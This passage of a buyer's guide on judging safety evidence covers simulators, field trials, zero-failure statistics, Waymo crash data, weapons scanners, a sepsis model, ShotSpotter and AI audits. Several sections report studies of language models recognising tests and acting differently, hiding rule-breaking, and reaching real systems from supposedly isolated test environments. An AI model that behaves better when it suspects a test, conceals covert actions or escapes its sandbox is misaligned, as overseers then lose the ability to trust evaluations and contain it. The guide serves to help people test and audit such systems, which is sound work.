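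Two related documents indicate what such an authority might look for. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that produces the simulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop on bringing virtual tests into other vehicle rules, where participants had yet to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility. In the meantime, an auditor can use IAMTS's *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021), a free industry guide to comparing simulators with physical tests.

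### Test environments for language models and agents

A test environment for an AI agent is a simulator too, although vendors rarely call it one. For the agent that pays suppliers, it might contain a fake accounts system, 200 invented invoices and a second language model that plays the suppliers. Even if the agent breaks no payment rules there, the vendor still has to show that the agent would behave the same way in a real accounts department.

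A test environment can make an agent look better than it is, just as a virtual yard can for a vehicle. Invented invoices are tidy and lack the crooked scans and handwritten corrections found among real ones. The fake payment system responds at once, but the real one may take a minute, and an agent that doesn't wait may pay again. A language model playing an angry supplier may give up after one polite refusal, much as the default driver in a vehicle simulation never gets close enough to crash.

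The vendor can also run matched trials here. It can copy 200 of last month's real invoices into the test environment, have the agent process the same invoices under supervision in the real system, and compare the two sets of decisions. If the agent makes 2 mistakes in the test environment and 15 in the real one, the test environment is too easy.

Unlike the yard vehicle, a language model can pick up clues that it is in a test and behave differently. Ordinary software does this only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did with diesel cars that reduced their emissions during official tests. A language model may learn to do it from its training text, which contains many descriptions of AI tests.

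In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, while people scored 0.92. Both recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chatbots. This is a concern for anyone who tests agents, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

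*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, describes training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user. After the training, the rate of covert actions in the researchers' tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. The rate in real use could therefore be higher than 0.4%, though the experiment can't show by how much.

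Both results concern models from 2025, so a vendor should repeat such measurements on the AI model in its product. The vendor can give the agent two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a company called "Example Ltd", and one without. If the agent breaks more rules in the second version, the vendor should not advertise the result of the first. Equal results are less informative, because the agent may have recognised both as tests. Searching the model's written reasoning for words like "test" also helps, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

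Testers can also build tests from real usage. They take recorded conversations, remove personal details, cut each one off before the AI system's reply, and have the new model write that reply. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described such tests, which they called "production evaluations". Because the conversations are real, they contain few of the clues that mark invented scenarios as tests, and their mix of topics matches what customers asked about, at least in the period when they were recorded.

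Developers of driving software similarly replay recorded journeys, but the other cars in a recording don't react if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did. Likewise, a recorded customer can't answer a question that only the new model would ask. Replays therefore work best for testing a single reply. An agent that takes twenty steps needs an environment that responds to each step, and testers have to simulate those responses.

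Somebody also has to check the assumption that a test environment is isolated from the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had reached real systems from test environments that their operators believed were isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents across six of 141,006 runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. A buyer who lets a vendor test an agent on a copy of the company's systems should ask who confirmed the isolation beforehand and who monitors the runs.

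### What to request, and signs of a weak claim

A vendor who has done this work should be able to hand over the following documents:

- a description of the simulator or test environment, with version numbers, that identifies which components were real and which limitations the vendor knows about
- the validation report, with the quantities compared, the matched trials, the date on which the vendor set the tolerance, the error in each condition and the range in which the match holds
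- the list of scenarios, with their sources and weights, marked to show which ones the developers used for tuning
- the results for the version on sale, including every failure and the spread between repeated runs
- for a language model or agent, complete transcripts of some test runs, the instructions it received, and any measurement of whether it recognised the tests

Buyers should be suspicious if the simulator has never produced a failure, since it may be unable to produce one. They should also be wary if the vendor answers questions about accuracy by pointing to realistic images, or gives only an average error. A tolerance dated after the trials deserves little trust, because the vendor could have chosen it to fit the results.

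If the vendor has no matched trials, the buyer can still use the simulation to find faults, since engineers can check each failure on the real product. But a pass supports only the first of the two claims, so the buyer should ask the vendor to remove any accident rate or percentage for real use that is based on a pass.

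## How to judge evidence from real use

If a vendor wants to quote an accident rate or a percentage for real use, it has to measure the product in real use. Field evidence consists of measurements in the setting where customers use the product, or in one that somebody has shown to be like it. Before relying on such measurements, a buyer should check that they meet four conditions:

1. The vendor measured the version it now sells, with the settings the customer will use.
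2. The places, people and weather fell within the operating conditions stated in the claim.
3. Somebody kept ground truth, an independent record of what really happened, and scored the product against it.
4. The vendor counted every trial, including those it stopped early or blamed on an operator.

Ground truth is often missing because it takes a lot of work to collect. For a weapons scanner at a school gate, it is a record of what was in every bag, but guards usually open only the bags that set off an alarm. They soon learn how many alarms are false, but not how many knives the scanner missed. If they log 40 alarms and find 5 knives, they still can't calculate the scanner's detection rate, because nobody knows whether pupils brought in 5 knives or 50.

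The record also has to be independent of the product's output. If accounts staff see a payment checker's verdict before they make their own decision, they may follow it, so their agreement is poor evidence that the checker was right.

### From staged trials to full use

Field evidence can come from four stages of a product's introduction. A careful vendor goes through them in order, because each stage exposes more people to a possible failure.

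| Stage | What happens with a weapons scanner | What it measures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged trial | Testers carry dummy weapons through a working entrance | The share of those weapons that the scanner detects | False alarms among ordinary visitors, and hiding places nobody thought of |
| Silent running | The scanner records its verdicts, but the guards can't see them and search bags as before | False alarms, and missed weapons if the guards search everyone | How guards and visitors react to alarms |
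| Limited release | One entrance uses the scanner for a month | Queues, staffing and the guards' reactions | Rare events and differences between sites |
| Full use with incident reports | Every school uses the scanner and reports failures | Rare failures and changes over time | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

Silent running suits software particularly well. The payment checker can log its verdicts for a month while the accounts staff approve and reject payments without seeing them. The vendor then compares the checker's verdicts with the staff's decisions, and somebody investigates each disagreement, since the staff make mistakes too. But because the checker never blocks anything, the month doesn't show what the AI agent does after a refusal. It might split the payment or try another system.

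Incident reports are hard to interpret without a count of how often customers used the product. Twelve missed weapons could be a good or a bad record for a scanner, depending on how many weapons people brought. The reports also depend on someone having a reason to file them. A school that finds a knife in a classroom may never connect it with the scanner at the gate.

### What a run without failures proves

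Suppose testers carry dummy weapons through the scanner 300 times and it detects every one. The vendor would like to advertise a detection rate of 100%, but a scanner that sometimes fails can also have a clean run. If it misses a share *p* of weapons, the chance of *n* detections in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

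(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is called the 95% upper limit. For 300 clean trials it is 1%, so the vendor can claim that the scanner misses under 1% of weapons like those in the trial. To claim under 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 clean trials.

A few failures raise the limit but don't make the evidence useless. With one failure, the equation also has to include the chance of exactly one miss:

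(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

| Failures in *n* trials | 95% upper limit | Limit for 300 trials | Trials needed to claim "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3/n | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1 | about 4.7/n | 1.6% | about 470 |
| 2 | about 6.3/n | 2.1% | about 630 |

The sum assumes that the trials are independent and that the failure rate stays the same throughout. Real trials often break these assumptions:

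- **Repeated conditions.** If the testers packed ten bags and carried each one through 30 times, they learned mostly about ten bags. If the scanner gives the same verdict on a bag every time, the vendor has 10 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper limit is 26%.
- **Updates midway.** If the vendor changed the software after trial 200, only the last 100 trials concern the product on sale. Their limit is 3%.
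- **Chosen sites.** A trial at a quiet entrance with trained guards supports a claim about such entrances. No number of extra trials there will show what happens at a crowded one.
- **Discarded trials.** A scanner that misses 1% of weapons has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300. If the vendor holds such a trial at 20 schools, there is a 63% chance that at least one school will have a clean run, and the vendor can put that school in its brochure.

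The buyer can guard against the last problem by asking the vendor, before testing starts, to write down the number of trials, the sites and the rules for excluding a trial.

### Rare harm and the 275 million miles

Road deaths show how demanding the same arithmetic becomes when the harm is rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *Driving to Safety*, which asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet without a single death needs

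3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. They concluded that developers couldn't rely on test driving alone. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites the paper as an argument for measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

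The figure is now mainly of historical interest because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly reached it with paying passengers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. When the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver.

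But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include it. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

In *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatalities would turn out. That is about right by the same arithmetic, since human drivers at the 2016 rate would have about 11 deaths in a billion miles, and a fleet with five or fewer would be significantly better. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a separate result on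 deaths.

### Waymo's crash record

For less severe crashes, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, the five areas where it has driven most. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
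|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row shows roughly 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

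Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by luck. The 3/n rule gives Waymo an upper limit of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

#### The human benchmark

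The human rates come from police records and estimates of how far people drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers covering 56.7 million miles, describes the method. The researchers adjust the human rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded streets have more crashes. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%.

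The choice of benchmark made a bigger difference in an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 977 crashes and other incidents that several companies had reported to the regulator NHTSA. They left out incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, which left 736. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About a fifth of the 736 met that test, including 64 involving driverless Waymos.

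Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes, much larger than 35%, but the two figures cover different crashes and different periods. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo, which drove mostly in the city, with people driving across the whole urban region, including Oakland. If the region's streets are easier to drive than the city's, that comparison makes Waymo look worse than a comparison within the city would.

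The outcome measured matters as much as the place. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), an article on the lack of a standard measure, quotes Waymo's advertising claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". A factor of ten fits the figures for serious injuries, but the 82% reduction in all injury crashes is a factor of between 5 and 6, and the reduction in the crashes that IIHS counted is a factor of about 3.

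#### Empty cars and self-written reports

Robotaxis often drive empty, so they have fewer occupants to injure in a crash. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 had no occupants. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using crashes from several operators. Among crashes above a certain severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. Waymo has a good answer to this. It says that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes.

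The crash reports are also weak as ground truth because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to read the written descriptions and compared them with the separate data fields in the same reports. Jang's method classed about 18% of the crashes with an open airbag as too minor to report to the police, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. The same happened in 7.5% of crashes with an injury. The language model's output also tended to match the company's account of who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7.

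Waymo's main comparison relies less on these descriptions. It uses the data fields for injuries and airbags, and police reports for serious injuries. Waymo publishes the list of crashes and the mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Insurance claims provide a further check. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims for human-driven cars from recent model years, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

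#### What the record leaves open

Critics also question which human drivers make a fair comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider that average a legitimate benchmark for how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". A city that wants to replace taxis might prefer a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo knows of no suitable public data on them.

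A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo's published record contains no New York miles, so the comparison mixes differences between drivers with differences between cities.

The crash record also combines many software versions. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for each one, and that it approves new releases through a separate safety process. The record is therefore evidence about the company's cars over several years, and only indirect evidence about the next update. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

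Some failures don't show up in crash counts. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to fix this. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo reported no collisions, so these incidents left its crash rate unchanged. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo said the new software was fully installed. Chen (2026) also reports the investigation in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

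A city official could reasonably conclude that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on ordinary streets in these areas. To judge how the cars behave around school buses, the official would need a different measurement, such as the share of stopped buses that the cars passed, checked against bus camera footage.

### Why "accuracy" misleads when danger is rare

Crash rates are at least measured per mile, but detectors often come with a single accuracy figure, which can leave out most of what a buyer needs to know.

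Suppose a scanner detects 95% of weapons and wrongly flags 2% of visitors who carry none. One visitor in 10,000 carries a weapon. Among 100,000 visitors, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a weapon | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Carries no weapon | about 2,000 | about 97,990 | 99,990 |

The scanner is right about 98% of visitors, but only about one alarm in 210 is real. At a school with 1,000 pupils, guards would deal with 20 false alarms every morning and find a weapon about once every two weeks. They would probably start waving people through, and the detection rate of the scanner and guards together would fall below 95%.

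The same arithmetic applied to the AI judge whose rejections were mostly false alarms when few specifications were wrong. Here the base rate, the share of people who carry a weapon, is even lower. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 12.

A vendor can make the same scanner look much better by testing it on 500 bags, half of which contain weapons. About 98% of the alarms would then be real. The vendor could truthfully print this figure, but it depends on a base rate of one in two. A buyer should ask for all four counts in the table and repeat the calculation with their own base rate.

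False alarms can also cause harm. In *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, Carder (2026) describes an AI detection system that identified six real firearms in one school district. Carder also describes a similar system elsewhere that mistook a bag of chips for a weapon and brought in the police.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, filed a complaint against Evolv Technologies. Its Express scanners were in more than 800 schools. According to the complaint, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

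The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and used it to stab another student. Staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, which Gizmodo reports was double the earlier rate.

A "50% false alarm rate" can mean that the scanner flagged half of all harmless visitors or that half of its alarms were false. Under the first meaning, a school with 1,000 pupils would have about 500 false alarms each morning. The second would be an excellent result, with only one false alarm for every weapon found. The first is much more likely here because the complaint describes the rate as a problem, but a buyer should always ask what total a percentage is based on.

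The episode also shows why a vendor has to state the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting. Almost any detector can find more weapons if it sounds more alarms. A brochure that combines the detection rate from a sensitive setting with the false alarm rate from a relaxed one describes performance that the scanner doesn't achieve at either setting. In 2023, Evolv introduced a setting intended to find more knives, but it told customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff.

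Evolv agreed to a settlement, and the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) asked a federal court to approve it. The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting detection, false alarms and test results, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the settlement but objected to part of the order. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. Evolv stressed in a statement that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology.

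The company has also pointed to weapons that its scanners found in Illinois and Kentucky schools. NBC Chicago obtained data from a district in Rockford, Illinois, where the scanners found five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops. Without a record of the knives that got through, these figures don't settle how well the scanners work, so both sides can use them.

New York City's 2024 trial of the scanners in subway stations had the same problem. The police reported 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. About 4% of scans gave a false alarm, and about 9% of alarms led to a knife. StateScoop reported that the Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure" because of the false alarms. The police may have found no guns because nobody carried one or because the scanners missed some. If they had sent officers through with test weapons, they could have measured the detection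 rate.

Evolv kept growing after the settlement. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026. This is evidence of demand for the scanners, but it doesn't show how well they detect weapons, so a school considering them should ask for staged trials of the current version and a month of alarm records from a similar school.

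### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals provide better ground truth than school gates, because staff eventually find out what was wrong with most patients. But the timing of their records can mislead. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells an AI model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation (a test by people other than the developer, on cases from somewhere new) in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

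Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported that its sepsis model scored 0.76 to 0.83 at ranking patients with sepsis above those without, where guessing would score 0.5. In Michigan, it scored 0.63. At the alarm level the researchers studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

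Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the alarm level would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alerts, but not the score of 0.63, because that score covers every possible alarm level. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The revised version uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and depends less on whether doctors have ordered antibiotics.

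Those last changes matter because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to the order may be repeating the doctor's suspicion. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested for this in a 2024 *NEJM AI* study of the older version. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. It was 53%, little better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

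All three figures use the same patients and diagnoses. A hospital that wants an early warning should therefore count an alert as a success only if it arrives before staff have begun to act. Silent running is a good way to measure this because doctors can't respond to alerts they don't see.

### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter uses microphones to listen for gunfire in cities. Software and human reviewers classify each loud noise, and the company, now called SoundThinking, alerts the police if the noise sounds like a shot. The company has advertised 97% accuracy, based on its records of alerts to many police departments, and paid an outside firm to review the calculation.

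That calculation counted mainly the errors that police reported. If officers found nothing and didn't tell the company that the alert was wrong, it counted as correct. A missed shooting counted as an error only if somebody learned of it another way and reported it. Officers have little reason to spend time on such reports, and they often can't know whether the noise was a gun or a firework. The figure therefore depends on both how often the system is wrong and how often customers report errors.

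In 2021, Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. In 2024, New York City's comptroller reported that officers confirmed shootings after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months it sampled. The company objected to treating the remaining alerts as mistakes, because people who fire a gun often leave before the police arrive and officers may not find the bullet casings in the dark. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024, although supporters argued that it helped the police reach wounded people sooner.

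The company's objection is fair, but it also applies to the company's own figure. An alert that nobody could confirm can't be counted as either a false alarm or a correct alert. The two figures differ so much mostly because the city's auditors counted only confirmed alerts as successes, while the company counted every alert that drew no complaint.

A buyer can avoid this dispute by asking how many alerts were confirmed, how many were refuted and how many remain unknown. If officers confirm 15 of 100 alerts and refute 5, and nobody knows about the other 80, the share of correct alerts is between 15% and 95%. To narrow that range, the city needs better evidence of what caused the alerts, such as footage from street cameras near some of the microphones, or staged tests in which officers fire guns and set off fireworks without telling the company when.

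## Who did the checking, and what audits and certificates cover

SoundThinking paid the firm that reviewed its 97% figure, while Chicago's Inspector General worked for the city. Both count as outside reviewers, so a restated claim needs to say who paid or employed the reviewer as well as who the reviewer was.

### What to ask about the checker

When a vendor advertises a weapons scanner as "independently tested", the vendor probably paid the laboratory for the test. This is normal and doesn't make the result false. But a laboratory that hopes for more work from the same vendor has a reason to be lenient, so the buyer should ask how much of the laboratory's income comes from that vendor.

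The choice of tests can matter more than who paid for them. If the vendor of a weapons scanner supplied the list of dummy weapons and left out ceramic knives, an honest laboratory would still report a clean result for a scanner that misses them.

Access limits what a checker can find. A laboratory that receives one scanner can measure how often the scanner detects dummy weapons, but can't tell whether schools receive the same version. It would need the vendor's build records to check the version, and the vendor's failure logs to learn which weapons have been hard to detect in the past.

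The buyer should also find out who could change the report. A vendor can reasonably correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but it should not be able to alter the conclusions. The checker should be free to disclose that something is missing and whether it mattered.

Finally, a published pass is weaker evidence if the contract would have let the vendor keep an unfavourable report secret. The buyer can ask to see the contract's publication clause and a list of all earlier tests, including any the vendor stopped.

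Who did the checking matters less when the buyer can repeat the check. Google's researchers tested Google's own proof system on the Signal protocol, but anyone can rerun the proofs. A buyer can't repeat last month's alarms at a school gate, and so has to rely much more on whoever recorded them.

| Who checks | Who usually chooses the tests | What the checker sees | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|
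| The vendor | The vendor | Everything | The vendor |
| A laboratory on commission | The vendor, or both together | What the vendor sends | Depends on the contract, often the vendor |
| An auditor with access | The auditor, within an agreed scope | Internal records, staff and systems | The auditor, often subject to redactions |
| A regulator | The regulator or the law | Whatever the law lets it demand | The regulator, subject to confidentiality rules |

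Real arrangements often fall between these rows. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of risks such as deception and hacking. It describes such work as open-ended testing in which the outside teams apply their own methods, so OpenAI influenced the topics, but the teams had some control over the tests. A regulator may also review the manufacturer's evidence without running its own tests, which is largely the approach in the new UN rules on automated driving.

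### What three common badges certify

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for an AI system, how the organisation assesses risks and what it does after an incident. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's requirements as process-oriented.

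The company that sells the yard vehicle could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its vehicle can't stop in the rain. An auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for reviewing braking tests and that engineers follow it, without measuring a stopping distance. The certificate is still somewhat useful, because a company with good procedures is more likely to notice the problem and tell its customers.

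Certification bodies issue these certificates, usually for three years with a shorter audit each year. A buyer should read the scope statement, because the certificate may cover only one office or one line of business.

#### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own system against the Act. Under the other route, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, known as a notified body, examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. Most uses the Act lists as high-risk need only internal control, so the CE mark on such a system may rest entirely on the provider's own check.

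A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. Under internal control, the provider issues a declaration and receives no certificate. In both cases, the provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, so the buyer should compare the version named in the documents with the version on sale.

Much of the evidence may concern procedures here too. Buscemi and colleagues propose checks for the Act's requirements and divide the checks into controls, such as documents and safeguards, and tests of the system's behavior. All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls. Five of the seven on robustness are tests, but some of these cover only whether the vendor ran a test. An auditor could tick "red teaming", in which testers attack the system, without asking how many attacks succeeded.

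The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should take the date from the current text on EUR-Lex, not a brochure. The European standards that would give vendors detailed criteria were still unfinished when Buscemi and colleagues wrote in December 2025. Following such a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's *Official Journal*, so a vendor who relies on one should be able to cite the listing.

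Many AI safety products, including the refund checker, probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. For these products, "EU AI Act compliant" would mean little more than that those rules don't apply.

#### AIUC-1 for AI agents

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The AI Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. An outside auditor examines the vendor's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data or take harmful actions. Certificates last a year, with new tests every three months.

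For the agent that pays suppliers, this would be more informative than an ISO certificate because testers have attacked the agent itself. But they don't know the buyer's payment policy, so they may never try to split a payment. The company behind the standard benefits from issuing more certificates, although it also has a reason to be strict if its insurance has to pay for failures.

| Badge | Object checked | Yardstick | Expiry |
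|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The standard's requirements for procedures | Usually three years |
| EU AI Act, internal control | One high-risk system, checked by its provider | The Act's requirements | No fixed date, but a new check after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The provider's quality management and the system's documents | The Act's requirements | Up to four or five years, or a substantial modification |
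| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | A private standard, with attack tests | One year |

### Levels of assurance for AI developers

Many AI safety products depend on an AI model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the vendor can't inspect how that company trains or tests it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors inspect this, and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

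| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with use of several versions of the AI model and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice |
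| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, logs and staff | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
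| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

The main difference between the levels is whether an audit can detect fraud or only error. Auditors at the two lower levels can catch careless mistakes, but at AAL-1 they take most of the company's statements at face value, and at AAL-2 they still assume that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

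In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and the two highest levels not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The cost figures are loose estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would benefit if the proposal were adopted.

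One of their recommendations suits small products just as well. An audit conclusion should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A report on an output filter might expire when the vendor replaces the AI model, even if that happens only two weeks after the audit.

### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can, however, require narrow redactions.

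METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how much redactions can matter. For eleven weeks from August, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its AI models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

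METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose which important evidence was missing. The work began before the October announcement, so different terms may apply now.

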